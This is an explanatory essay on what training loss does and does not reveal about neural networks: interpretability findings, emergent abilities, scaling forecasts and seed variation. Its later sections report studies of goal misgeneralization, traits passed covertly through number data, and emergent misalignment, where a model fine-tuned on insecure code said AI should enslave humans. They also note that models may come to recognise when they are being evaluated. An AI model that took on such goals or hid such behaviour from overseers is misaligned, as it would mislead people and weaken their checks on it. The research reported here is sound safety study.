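Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks often don't use the method above, which they called the clock. They found networks that used another method, which they named the pizza. A pizza network averages the two positions on the circle instead of multiplying them. The average of the points at angles *wa* and *wb* lies on a line through the center at angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, so its direction still encodes the sum. But its distance from the center is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. When the two points are nearly opposite each other, their average is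 close to the center and its direction is of little use, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for those pairs.

Small changes to the architecture or the settings pushed networks from one method toward the other, and some networks used several methods in parallel. If networks always varied this much, even a complete description of one would be a poor guide to another.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) disputed that reading in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem is that a number can be identified by its remainders after division by several suitable numbers, none of which is enough alone. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the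 correct answer does well in every group. This is how the frequencies 14 and 35 ruled out the answer that was wrong by 8.

The two sides disagree more about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm than about the networks themselves. Clock and pizza networks differ measurably, because only the pizza network has trouble with particular pairs of inputs. But both use waves, several frequencies and a final vote. Hayek's distinction fits this case well. Before training such a network, a researcher can make the falsifiable prediction that it will use a handful of frequencies, but which ones it uses depends on the seed.

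### Tracing circuits in a large model

An addition network does a single task with known right answers, so it might be unusually organized. In 2025, Anthropic looked for mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from 2024, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from up to 30 million features that are each rarely active and easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next word, and kept the strongest links. They then checked the resulting diagram by turning features up or down in the original model.

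*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model carried out several tasks. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model activated features for possible rhyme words before it began the second line.

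The Texas experiment bears most directly on Weaver's question. The same California features would not produce "Sacramento" in a prompt that asked for something else about the state, so their effect depends on what else is active. The researchers could also swap one state for another while the rest of the mechanism kept working, which shows that the parts are fairly separable, like the spring in Weaver's watch.

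The evidence is selective, though. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those. The substitute model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time, so each diagram needs correction terms for what it misses. The method also doesn't explain how the model chooses which earlier tokens to draw on, which is a large part of what a transformer computes. Circuits like these show that some of a large model's computation is organized, but not how much. The rest could be a mass of small, loosely related contributions.

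### Published claims that networks are complex systems

*Complexity from Adaptive-Symmetries Breaking* (Li, 2022) uses Weaver's terms, calling a deep network an organized complex system and contrasting it with the disorganized systems of statistical physics. The paper's main reason is that a network consists of many nonlinear units in a hierarchy, and the whole is not a simple sum of what the units do.

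Nonlinear neurons and depth can't show that a trained network is organized. An untrained network has both, yet its statistics follow from the central limit theorem. A gas is also disorganized, even though its molecules interact nonlinearly when they collide.

Li's account of training is more useful. At the start, every small circuit in the network is equally likely to push the output up or down, which Li calls a symmetry. Training examples break the symmetry in some circuits, which then carry information about the data, while others stay symmetric and remain available for further learning. On this view, organization comes in degrees and grows during training, much as the pruning experiments suggest. Li's experiments support this view less strongly, because they used an image network with 12 layers and about 10 million weights on a two-category task, and the theory they test is mainly about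 why training can reach zero error.

Another argument uses the criteria in James Ladyman and Karoline Wiesner's *What Is a Complex System?* (2020). By their definition, a complex system must have many elements with many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to its surroundings, along with at least one typical product such as robustness or self-organization. Some writers on AI alignment have argued that a network in training qualifies. It has many neurons and weights, and data keeps flowing in from outside. It has feedback because each update changes the signals that determine the next one. These writers argue that it has disorder because its control is decentralized. In their account, each weight's update depends only on the signals passing between the two neurons it connects, and nothing directs the process as a whole.

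Control is only partly decentralized during training. Each weight's update is computed locally from two signals, but one of them comes backward from the output and depends on all the weights along the way.

A more serious problem is that the criteria are too easy to meet. A linear formula with a million coefficients, fitted by gradient descent to a stream of data, also has many elements, local updates, feedback and openness. It is robust too, since losing a few coefficients rarely matters. If anything, one would expect robustness from a disorganized system, just as losing a few customers barely affects an insurer. Shuffling 5 percent of GPT-2's weights has little effect, which is compatible with either kind of complexity. Its collapse when 50 percent are shuffled is better evidence of organization.

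## Can a model's capabilities be predicted from its loss?

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an early paper from Anthropic, argued that forecasting the loss of a large training run doesn't tell a developer what the finished model will be able to do. One of its examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3 models. Those with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Going from 13 to 175 billion weights lowers the loss by about 18 percent according to OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, and the loss curve doesn't show where addition begins to work.

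Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The jump came at different amounts of training computation in different model families. For arithmetic, it came at about 2 × 10²² operations in GPT-3 and about 10²³ in Google's LaMDA.

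### How the metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A test of addition usually gives credit only when every digit is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token probability *p*, regardless of the other tokens. The chance of a fully correct answer is then *p*¹⁰, or *e*^(−10*L*), where *L* = −log *p* is the loss per token.

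| Probability of each correct token | Loss on those tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.69 | 0.1 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.51 | 0.6 percent |
| 70 percent | 0.36 | 2.8 percent |
| 80 percent | 0.22 | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.11 | 35 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.01 | 90 percent |

Someone who saw only the last column would report that the model had no ability at first and then improved suddenly, even though the probability for each token rose steadily. This makes the GPT-3 results look much less mysterious. If a sum has four digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent on whole sums correspond to getting 32, 53 and 95 percent of digits right.

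Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics: exact match with the right answer, and a grade for multiple-choice questions. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became gradual. They also created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsher metric.

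This is a good explanation of why the curves are steep. The jump still matters, because a bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten still fails. Long tasks also remain hard to forecast. If a forecaster expects 95 percent accuracy per token and the true figure is 93, they will expect 60 percent of ten-token answers to be right, but only 48 percent will be. For hundred-token answers, the forecast is 0.6 percent and the result is 0.07 percent, so the forecast is about eight times too high. When every step has to succeed, the probabilities multiply instead of adding up like an insurer's deaths, so a small error about one step grows with the number of steps.

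OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes a forecast of how often the model would pass tests on a subset of programming problems. The company averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, which turns the product back into a sum, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was accurate. But OpenAI also reported that performance on a single problem may occasionally get worse with scale, and the method requires smaller models that already solve some of the problems.

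In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, even with continuous metrics, models performed at the level of guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and only then began to improve. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, so loss was a good guide to capability in these experiments. Still, the researchers learned where the threshold lay by training models that crossed it.

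### Average scores and single tasks

Researchers have since looked for scaling laws that connect loss to test results directly. Gadre and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion weights and proposed the formula

Err(*L*) = ε − *k e*^(−γ*L*)

Here Err is the average share of wrong answers across a set of tasks, and ε, *k* and γ are constants to fit. As the loss *L* falls, the exponential term grows and the error falls below its starting level, ε. The researchers predicted the average error of two larger runs using experiments that took a twentieth of the computing power. They averaged over 17 tasks on which small models already did clearly better than guessing, and left predicting the error on individual tasks to future work.

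Results on individual tasks were much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the data from that study one task at a time. Results improved predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, larger models sometimes did worse, and sometimes the results showed no trend or stayed flat and then jumped. Changing the training text or the text used to measure loss could also change a task's pattern, so a law that one laboratory finds may not hold in another.

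The 39 percent figure probably understates how predictable capabilities are for current models. The models were small, and small models that only guess on a hard task will produce a flat or trendless curve however larger models perform. Lourie and colleagues also say that better measurement and fitting might overcome some of the difficulty. But a developer trying to predict a new ability has the same problem, because their small models can't yet do the task.

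On a multiple-choice test, a model's loss can fall while its score gets worse. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20 percent and the most likely wrong option 10 percent, with the rest spread over other text. A larger model gives them 30 and 35 percent. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.61 to 1.20, but the larger model chooses the wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) identified this as one reason such scores are hard to forecast. Predicting them requires knowing how probability moves among the particular wrong answers, which the loss on the right answer doesn't measure.

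*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what developers can learn about large training runs from small ones, reports a more hopeful result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025). They found a stable relation between pretraining loss and capability as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. The relation held across changes in size, settings, architecture and even tokenization. The overview calls this perplexity-capability correspondence.

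This is compatible with the irregular results of Lourie and colleagues, who also held the data fixed in part of their analysis. Two models trained on the same text may have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, in which case a developer can use one model's results to predict another's at that loss. But nobody knows what abilities go with a loss of 0.70 until some model has reached it. Predicting abilities at a lower loss requires knowing the shape of the curve beyond the data, and for most single tasks in the 2025 analysis the shape was irregular.

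### Runs with and without a skill

All of this assumes that a recipe and a size determine what a model can do. Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) by training many small transformers that differed only in their random seed. In one experiment, they trained the networks to add and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others did badly.

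The researchers then drew scaling curves in the usual way, with one run at each size and the same seed throughout. They could easily find one seed for which the ability appeared suddenly and another for which it improved smoothly. A curve jumped when one run was in the low group and the run at the next size up was in the high group.

An average score can hide the difference between runs that have a skill and runs that don't. Suppose runs with the skill score 90 percent and runs without it score 10 percent.

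| Network size | Share of runs with the skill | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| Small | 30 percent | 34 percent |
| Medium | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Large | 70 percent | 66 percent |
| Largest | 90 percent | 82 percent |

The average score rises by 16 points at every step, but no run scores near 50 percent. A researcher with a hundred medium-sized runs could estimate the average to within about 4 points, but the average is a poor description of the single result a company gets when it trains one large model.

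This complicates both sides of the dispute over emergence. Zhao and colleagues found that the split between runs that acquired the skill and runs that didn't persisted when they used a continuous loss on the task, so the choice of metric wasn't causing it. But models didn't acquire the skill at a fixed size either. The probability that a run would acquire it changed gradually with size.

The overall loss would do little to distinguish the two groups. A skill might matter for only one token in 100,000 of ordinary text, and lacking it might add 1 to the loss on that token. Two runs that differ only in this skill would then differ by 0.00001 in overall loss. The variation between seeds in OpenAI's 2020 experiments was about 0.02, two thousand times as large. If many such skills exist, as in the quantization model, their combined effect on the loss can follow a smooth curve, but a developer can't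 tell from that curve whether a model has any particular skill.

We don't know how far this applies to the largest models. Zhao and colleagues also found such variation in multiple-choice questions and grammar, but nobody repeats a frontier training run a hundred times to measure it. Vyas and colleagues found that sufficiently wide networks agreed even on single examples, which is some evidence that larger models vary less. A skill that half of all small runs miss might appear in practically every large one. In that case the uncertainty would be greatest for skills near the limit of what a model can learn, which are also the skills people most want to forecast.

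### The same loss with different capabilities

These studies mostly compare pretrained models. The models that companies release have also been through post-training, and the losses published in late 2026 show how much difference this makes. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
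|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores come from an index that oaoage abbreviates as AECI, apparently a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, uses indices to combine many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a mathematics index on the same scale. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*. The model's chance of answering correctly is

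1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

and a computer finds the values that best fit all the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, defines 130 on this scale and GPT-5, from 2025, defines 150. The difference of 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 is therefore slightly larger than the difference between those two models. Epoch AI itself puts o3 at 147, with an uncertainty of a point or two, which barely changes the comparison.

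Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured the loss before that stage, so the loss could not reflect the gain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet are a smaller example. According to oaoage, they had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 is a more informative case than o3 because it had the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, as its lower loss would suggest, but 12 points lower than o3. So pretraining loss alone can't predict what a finished model will do, even when one company measures all its models on the same text.

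The comparison doesn't refute the correspondence between loss and capability in pretrained models, because that claim doesn't cover reinforcement learning. It is also consistent with Pachocki's view that most other methods are "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it. On this view, o3's training drew out abilities latent in a model with GPT-4o's loss.

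That may be true, but it makes the loss less useful for forecasting. In early 2024 nobody could have calculated from a loss of 0.904 that reinforcement learning would take such a model to 149. If every later gain counts as something the base model could already do, its potential is known only after those gains appear. Researchers could test the idea by giving the same post-training to several base models with different losses. If the loss measures potential, the models with lower loss should reliably end up more capable, by a predictable amount.

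### Why loss and capability sped up at different times

The two measures also differ on when progress accelerated. Cotra and Denain showed that OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. But according to Techkoll, METR sees no break at that time in the ECI or its own METR Capability Index.

Capability scores had started rising faster earlier. The first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best models on its index improved by 14 points a year after that, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In April 2026 it reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. The loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat for most of that period. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from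 GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation in a research note on December 5, 2026. According to Techkoll, they hypothesize that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens. A model that uses a long chain of working well can check its steps, abandon a bad approach and try another. The ECI and METR's index both allow flexible use of output tokens, so they reflect improvements in this skill that a base model's loss would not. The researchers suggest that the balance between the two factors has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

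As an invented example, suppose that a capability score rises by 14 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, better use of output tokens contributes 12 points and better pretraining contributes 2. In 2026, they contribute 5 and 9. The trend in loss would then break sharply between the two years, even though the score rose at a steady rate.

METR presents this as a possible explanation in an unfinished note that had less review than its research reports. The hypothesis fits the history of reasoning models well. The timing is its weak point, because progress in using tokens would have to slow at about the time pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power to pretraining. Alternatively, a given fall in loss may add fewer points than one might expect, or the break in the loss may be partly an artifact. Testing models that must answer immediately, without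 written working, would help check the hypothesis. If it is right, scores on such a test should have started to rise faster in early 2026.

### Pachocki's forecast

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he doesn't know what these capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the forecast at length in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

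The window is close to the loss of about 0.76 at which OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. A model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 47 percent at a loss of 0.76, and 51 percent at 0.68. If the loss fell by the same amount on every token, this small change would make a particular passage of a hundred tokens *e*⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable. But the calculation does not show which passages will benefit. The improvement is uneven, and a model may gain most on tokens that nobody cares about, such as the formatting of comments.

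When OpenAI published its graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the loss axis, as Mowshowitz quotes him. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming performance is a partial exception, although it related a pass rate to computing power and concerned a task that smaller models could already do to some extent. The objection seems right for abilities that no earlier model had, such as proving long-open theorems, because researchers matched those abilities to points on the loss curve after observing them.

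Hayek would not have required Pachocki to name the particular capabilities. But the visitor in Hayek's rug example, who expects diamonds and meanders, would know at once that the prediction was wrong if the rug had stripes. The phrase "transformative capabilities" doesn't identify a kind of pattern. It is closer to predicting a striking rug, because it indicates roughly how important the new abilities will be but not whether they will be in biology, persuasion, programming or something else.

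Pachocki's forecast would be wrong if OpenAI's models passed through the window and were no more useful than their predecessors. But he does not say how to measure what counts as transformative or by when the capabilities should appear. The remark that OpenAI may not be testing for them also makes it hard to show that the forecast has failed, because a defender could say that the capabilities exist but nobody has found them. The experience with o3 gives this defense some support, since reinforcement learning can bring out abilities long after pretraining has ended.

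Two other expectations in the same passage are better pattern predictions. Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated. Researchers already have tests for both. If models inside the window recognized evaluations no more often than models at 0.76 on the same tests, that would be clear evidence against the second expectation.

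The loss figure also needs adjusting before anyone can check the forecast at another company. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. In a comment on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could also deliberately raise the loss while hardly hurting the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed this would be possible on a known set of text, but thought most other measures would be easier to game.

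A stronger version of the forecast would name a broad group of tasks that current models fail, a score that would count as a breakthrough, and a deadline for reaching that score after a model enters the window. It would also hold post-training fixed, so that a gain like o3's could not be mistaken for the effect of a lower loss. Forecasters who know the model's expected loss could then predict which tasks it will solve, and others could do the same knowing only its release date. If the first group did no better, knowing the loss would not have improved the predictions.

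## Does the loss determine what goals and behaviors a model learns?

Pachocki's forecast was about what future models will be able to do, not how they will use their abilities. The loss doesn't determine how a model will use its abilities, because it depends only on the model's outputs for the inputs in the data. Two models that give the same output for every one of those inputs have exactly the same loss, but they may respond very differently to other inputs. A test set from the same source as the training data can reveal that a model has merely memorized its examples, but it can't show how the model will behave in situations that the source never produces.

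Few situations are completely absent from the trillions of tokens a large language model learns from, but many are rare. A difference that appears only in rare situations hardly affects the average loss, as with the rare skills in the previous section.

The argument shows that two such models can exist, but not that training is equally likely to produce either. Gradient descent starts from particular weights and adjusts them in small steps within a particular architecture, which may strongly favor one model over the other (a preference called an inductive bias). The training recipe could therefore determine how a model behaves even though the loss doesn't. The most direct test is to repeat the training with different random seeds and compare the results.

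### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses reinforcement learning, so a reward takes the place of the loss, but the argument is the same. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a computer-generated level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going for the coin and running to the end would earn the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

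Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it were maximizing a different reward. An overall score can easily hide the problem by making it look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, so most of the coins the standard agent got were probably just in its way.

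Identifying which goal an agent has learned also takes further experiments. Running toward a wall would have worked as well as running to the right, so Langosco and colleagues needed extra tests to favor the second description. The network's two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, had also learned different substitutes for the coin.

Although the reward did not determine which goal the agent would learn, the same failure appeared across several random seeds. In another experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The reward did not favor color over shape, so the preference must have come from the rest of the training setup.

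A small change to the data also changed the goal. When only 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents became much better at going for the coin. If an agent that ignores coins still picks up 55 percent of the randomly placed ones, it misses the coin in only 0.9 percent of all training levels, and its average reward is about 9.9 points instead of 10. A difference of less than 1 percent in average reward was therefore enough to separate two goals that lead to very different behavior when the coin moves.

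*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun failure and found another fix. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near one corner, and those agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese appeared across quite a large region. So a researcher can predict that more varied data will help, but not how much variety a new task needs.

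### A hundred copies of BERT

Other ambiguous data produce different behavior from one seed to the next. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that chooses the answer.

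On the standard test, the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the questions, and all 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 questions.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to detect a shortcut. A model can do fairly well on ordinary examples by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. By that rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The rule ignores how the words are connected, as does the word count that doesn't distinguish who bit whom. On such pairs, the copies scored from 0 to 66.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so a copy that scored 0 had consistently applied a wrong rule.

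A later study, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes other researchers' comparison of the weights of these copies. They found that the copies that used sentence structure and the copies that relied on shared words were in separate basins of the loss landscape, with a region of higher loss between them. Training had therefore produced two different solutions with practically the same loss, and which one a copy reached depended on chance.

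The variation was also concentrated in one of the special test's six main categories. McCoy and colleagues found reasonably consistent results on the other five. The data were ambiguous in both CoinRun and the BERT experiment, but the inductive bias clearly favored one answer in CoinRun and left two answers almost equally likely in BERT. We can't use the underdetermination argument to tell these cases apart in advance.

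### Repeating pretraining

Unlike the copies of BERT, which shared their pretraining, the fifty runs of van der Wal and colleagues differed in theirs, and much of the outcome was stable. On multiple-choice tests where the models could do better than guessing, overall accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs among the largest models. Those were also the two runs in which the loss had suddenly spiked during training, so here a sign of the difference was visible in the loss. The information about grammar and meaning that the researchers could extract from the models' internal states also developed similarly across seeds.

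Their individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *a* is the share of questions on which two models agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If *c* is a quarter, as for random guesses among four options, two models with this κ give the same answer to five questions in eight. Agreement had been higher early on, with a κ of about 0.7 after roughly a thousand steps, before it fell.

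Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in the probabilities that models give to the next token. Runs with different seeds quickly became alike, then moved apart, and later slowly came together again, though this last step happened faster in larger models and never in the smaller ones. Runs agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". Common tokens make up most of the average that training reduces, so the loss should constrain predictions of them most tightly. If the trend with size continues, seeds may matter less in frontier models than in these experiments, though their effect would shrink last in rare situations.

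Different training runs can also make the same mistake. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a temporary stage in which models do worse than chance on a test with a repeated name. The stage appeared in all nine 160-million-weight runs that the study checked, whether the seed, the data order or the starting weights varied. Replacing the second occurrence of the name with another name made the right answer more likely in every run. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7 percent, but it was 14.7 percent in one run and 36.3 percent in another. A researcher could predict the mistake and its cause in a new run, but not exactly how far accuracy would fall.

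Chang, Kuo and colleagues compared 150 models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) and found a similar division in safety behavior. How often a model refuses requests depends strongly on the data, but which requests it refuses depends mainly on its particular pretraining run.

### What fine-tuning inherits

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has tendencies, and the fine-tuning loss covers only the fine-tuning examples. Two models can therefore learn the same examples and keep different tendencies on other inputs.

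Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning two open models, OLMo and T5, on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three seeds for every combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing a higher number after a question that mentions a high one. The seed changed the scores somewhat, but models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

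Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found the same kind of inheritance in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favored words associated with agency, and those built on Google's Gemma favored words associated with communion, or social connection. The difference remained when the researchers used the same preference data and procedure, and they traced it to the pretrained models' probabilities. They could therefore see the tendency before fine-tuning began by examining those probabilities, but not by looking at the loss.

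Studies from 2026 that repeat post-training with different seeds suggest that the direction of a change is often more stable than its size. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the political balance of the training data in eleven steps, using three models and five sequences of training methods. The general pattern with all three seeds was that models exaggerated imbalances in the data. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) trained a model to answer in a certain style and found slightly more stereotyped answers as a side effect, with increases of 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points across three seeds. Only the first increase is clearly distinguishable from zero.

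The effect of the seed also depends on the data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) measured how often image generators produced unsafe images. When 1.21 percent of the training images were unsafe, the training seed accounted for 6 percent of the variation in that rate. When none of the training images were unsafe, the seed accounted for 55 percent, mostly because two of the five runs had lower rates than the others. A developer who measured the seed's effect with one data set could therefore badly misjudge it for another.

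### Preferences that pass through numbers

A surprising case of inheritance is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a properly formatted number sequence, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the teacher's answers. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward. Training on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls had no comparable effect.

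The numbers don't seem to contain a code for owls, since the effect didn't appear when the researchers put the same sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them. The effect also generally failed when the teacher and student were different models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could pass preferences to each other. An OpenAI developer has reportedly said that they started from the same weights.

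Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. In outline, suppose that both models start with weights θ₀ and that the teacher's weights move by a small amount Δ as it learns a trait. Its outputs on some set of inputs then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* lists how fast each output changes with each weight. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one small gradient step toward copying those outputs moves by ε*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where ε depends on the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

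Δ · (ε*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ε|*J*Δ|²

This can't be negative, whatever the inputs are. Unless it is zero, the student moves partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, even if it is only copying numbers. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the same movement Δ would have a different effect in a different network.

The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't determine how large the effect will be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile in practice. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by keeping the original weights fixed and learning a correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. In open models, students picked up the preference most strongly at an intermediate rank, which differed between animals, and the preference disappeared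 when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf 50.4 percent of the time when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, compared with 8.9 percent before fine-tuning. Without those instructions, the figure was only 12.9 percent.

These results weaken the claim that subliminal learning is a general danger, though Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation holds for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method. The results also support the view that training is organized. The same list of numbers can make a student model prefer owls or leave it unchanged, depending on the student's starting weights and even on the text around the numbers. No inventory of the training data could reveal this, because the effect depends on how the data relate to what is already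 in the network. This dependence on relations is very close to Hayek's definition of organized complexity.

### Broad effects of narrow training

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026; experiment first published in February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. The researchers call this emergent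 misalignment.

The fine-tuning loss measured only how well the model reproduced the insecure code. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved normally could also have fitted the examples, but the inductive bias works against this narrow solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues as showing that training reaches the broadly misaligned solution much more easily than the narrow one.

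In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The answers were the same, so the difference must have come from how they related to the requests. The researchers suggest that the model's behavior depends on the intent the examples imply.

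Emergent misalignment is regular in several ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. The copies gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively. Other researchers have found the effect in models including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. A model can also pass the misalignment to another model through numbers. Cloud and colleagues had a GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code generate numbers, filtered out 34 with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the rest. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the controls.

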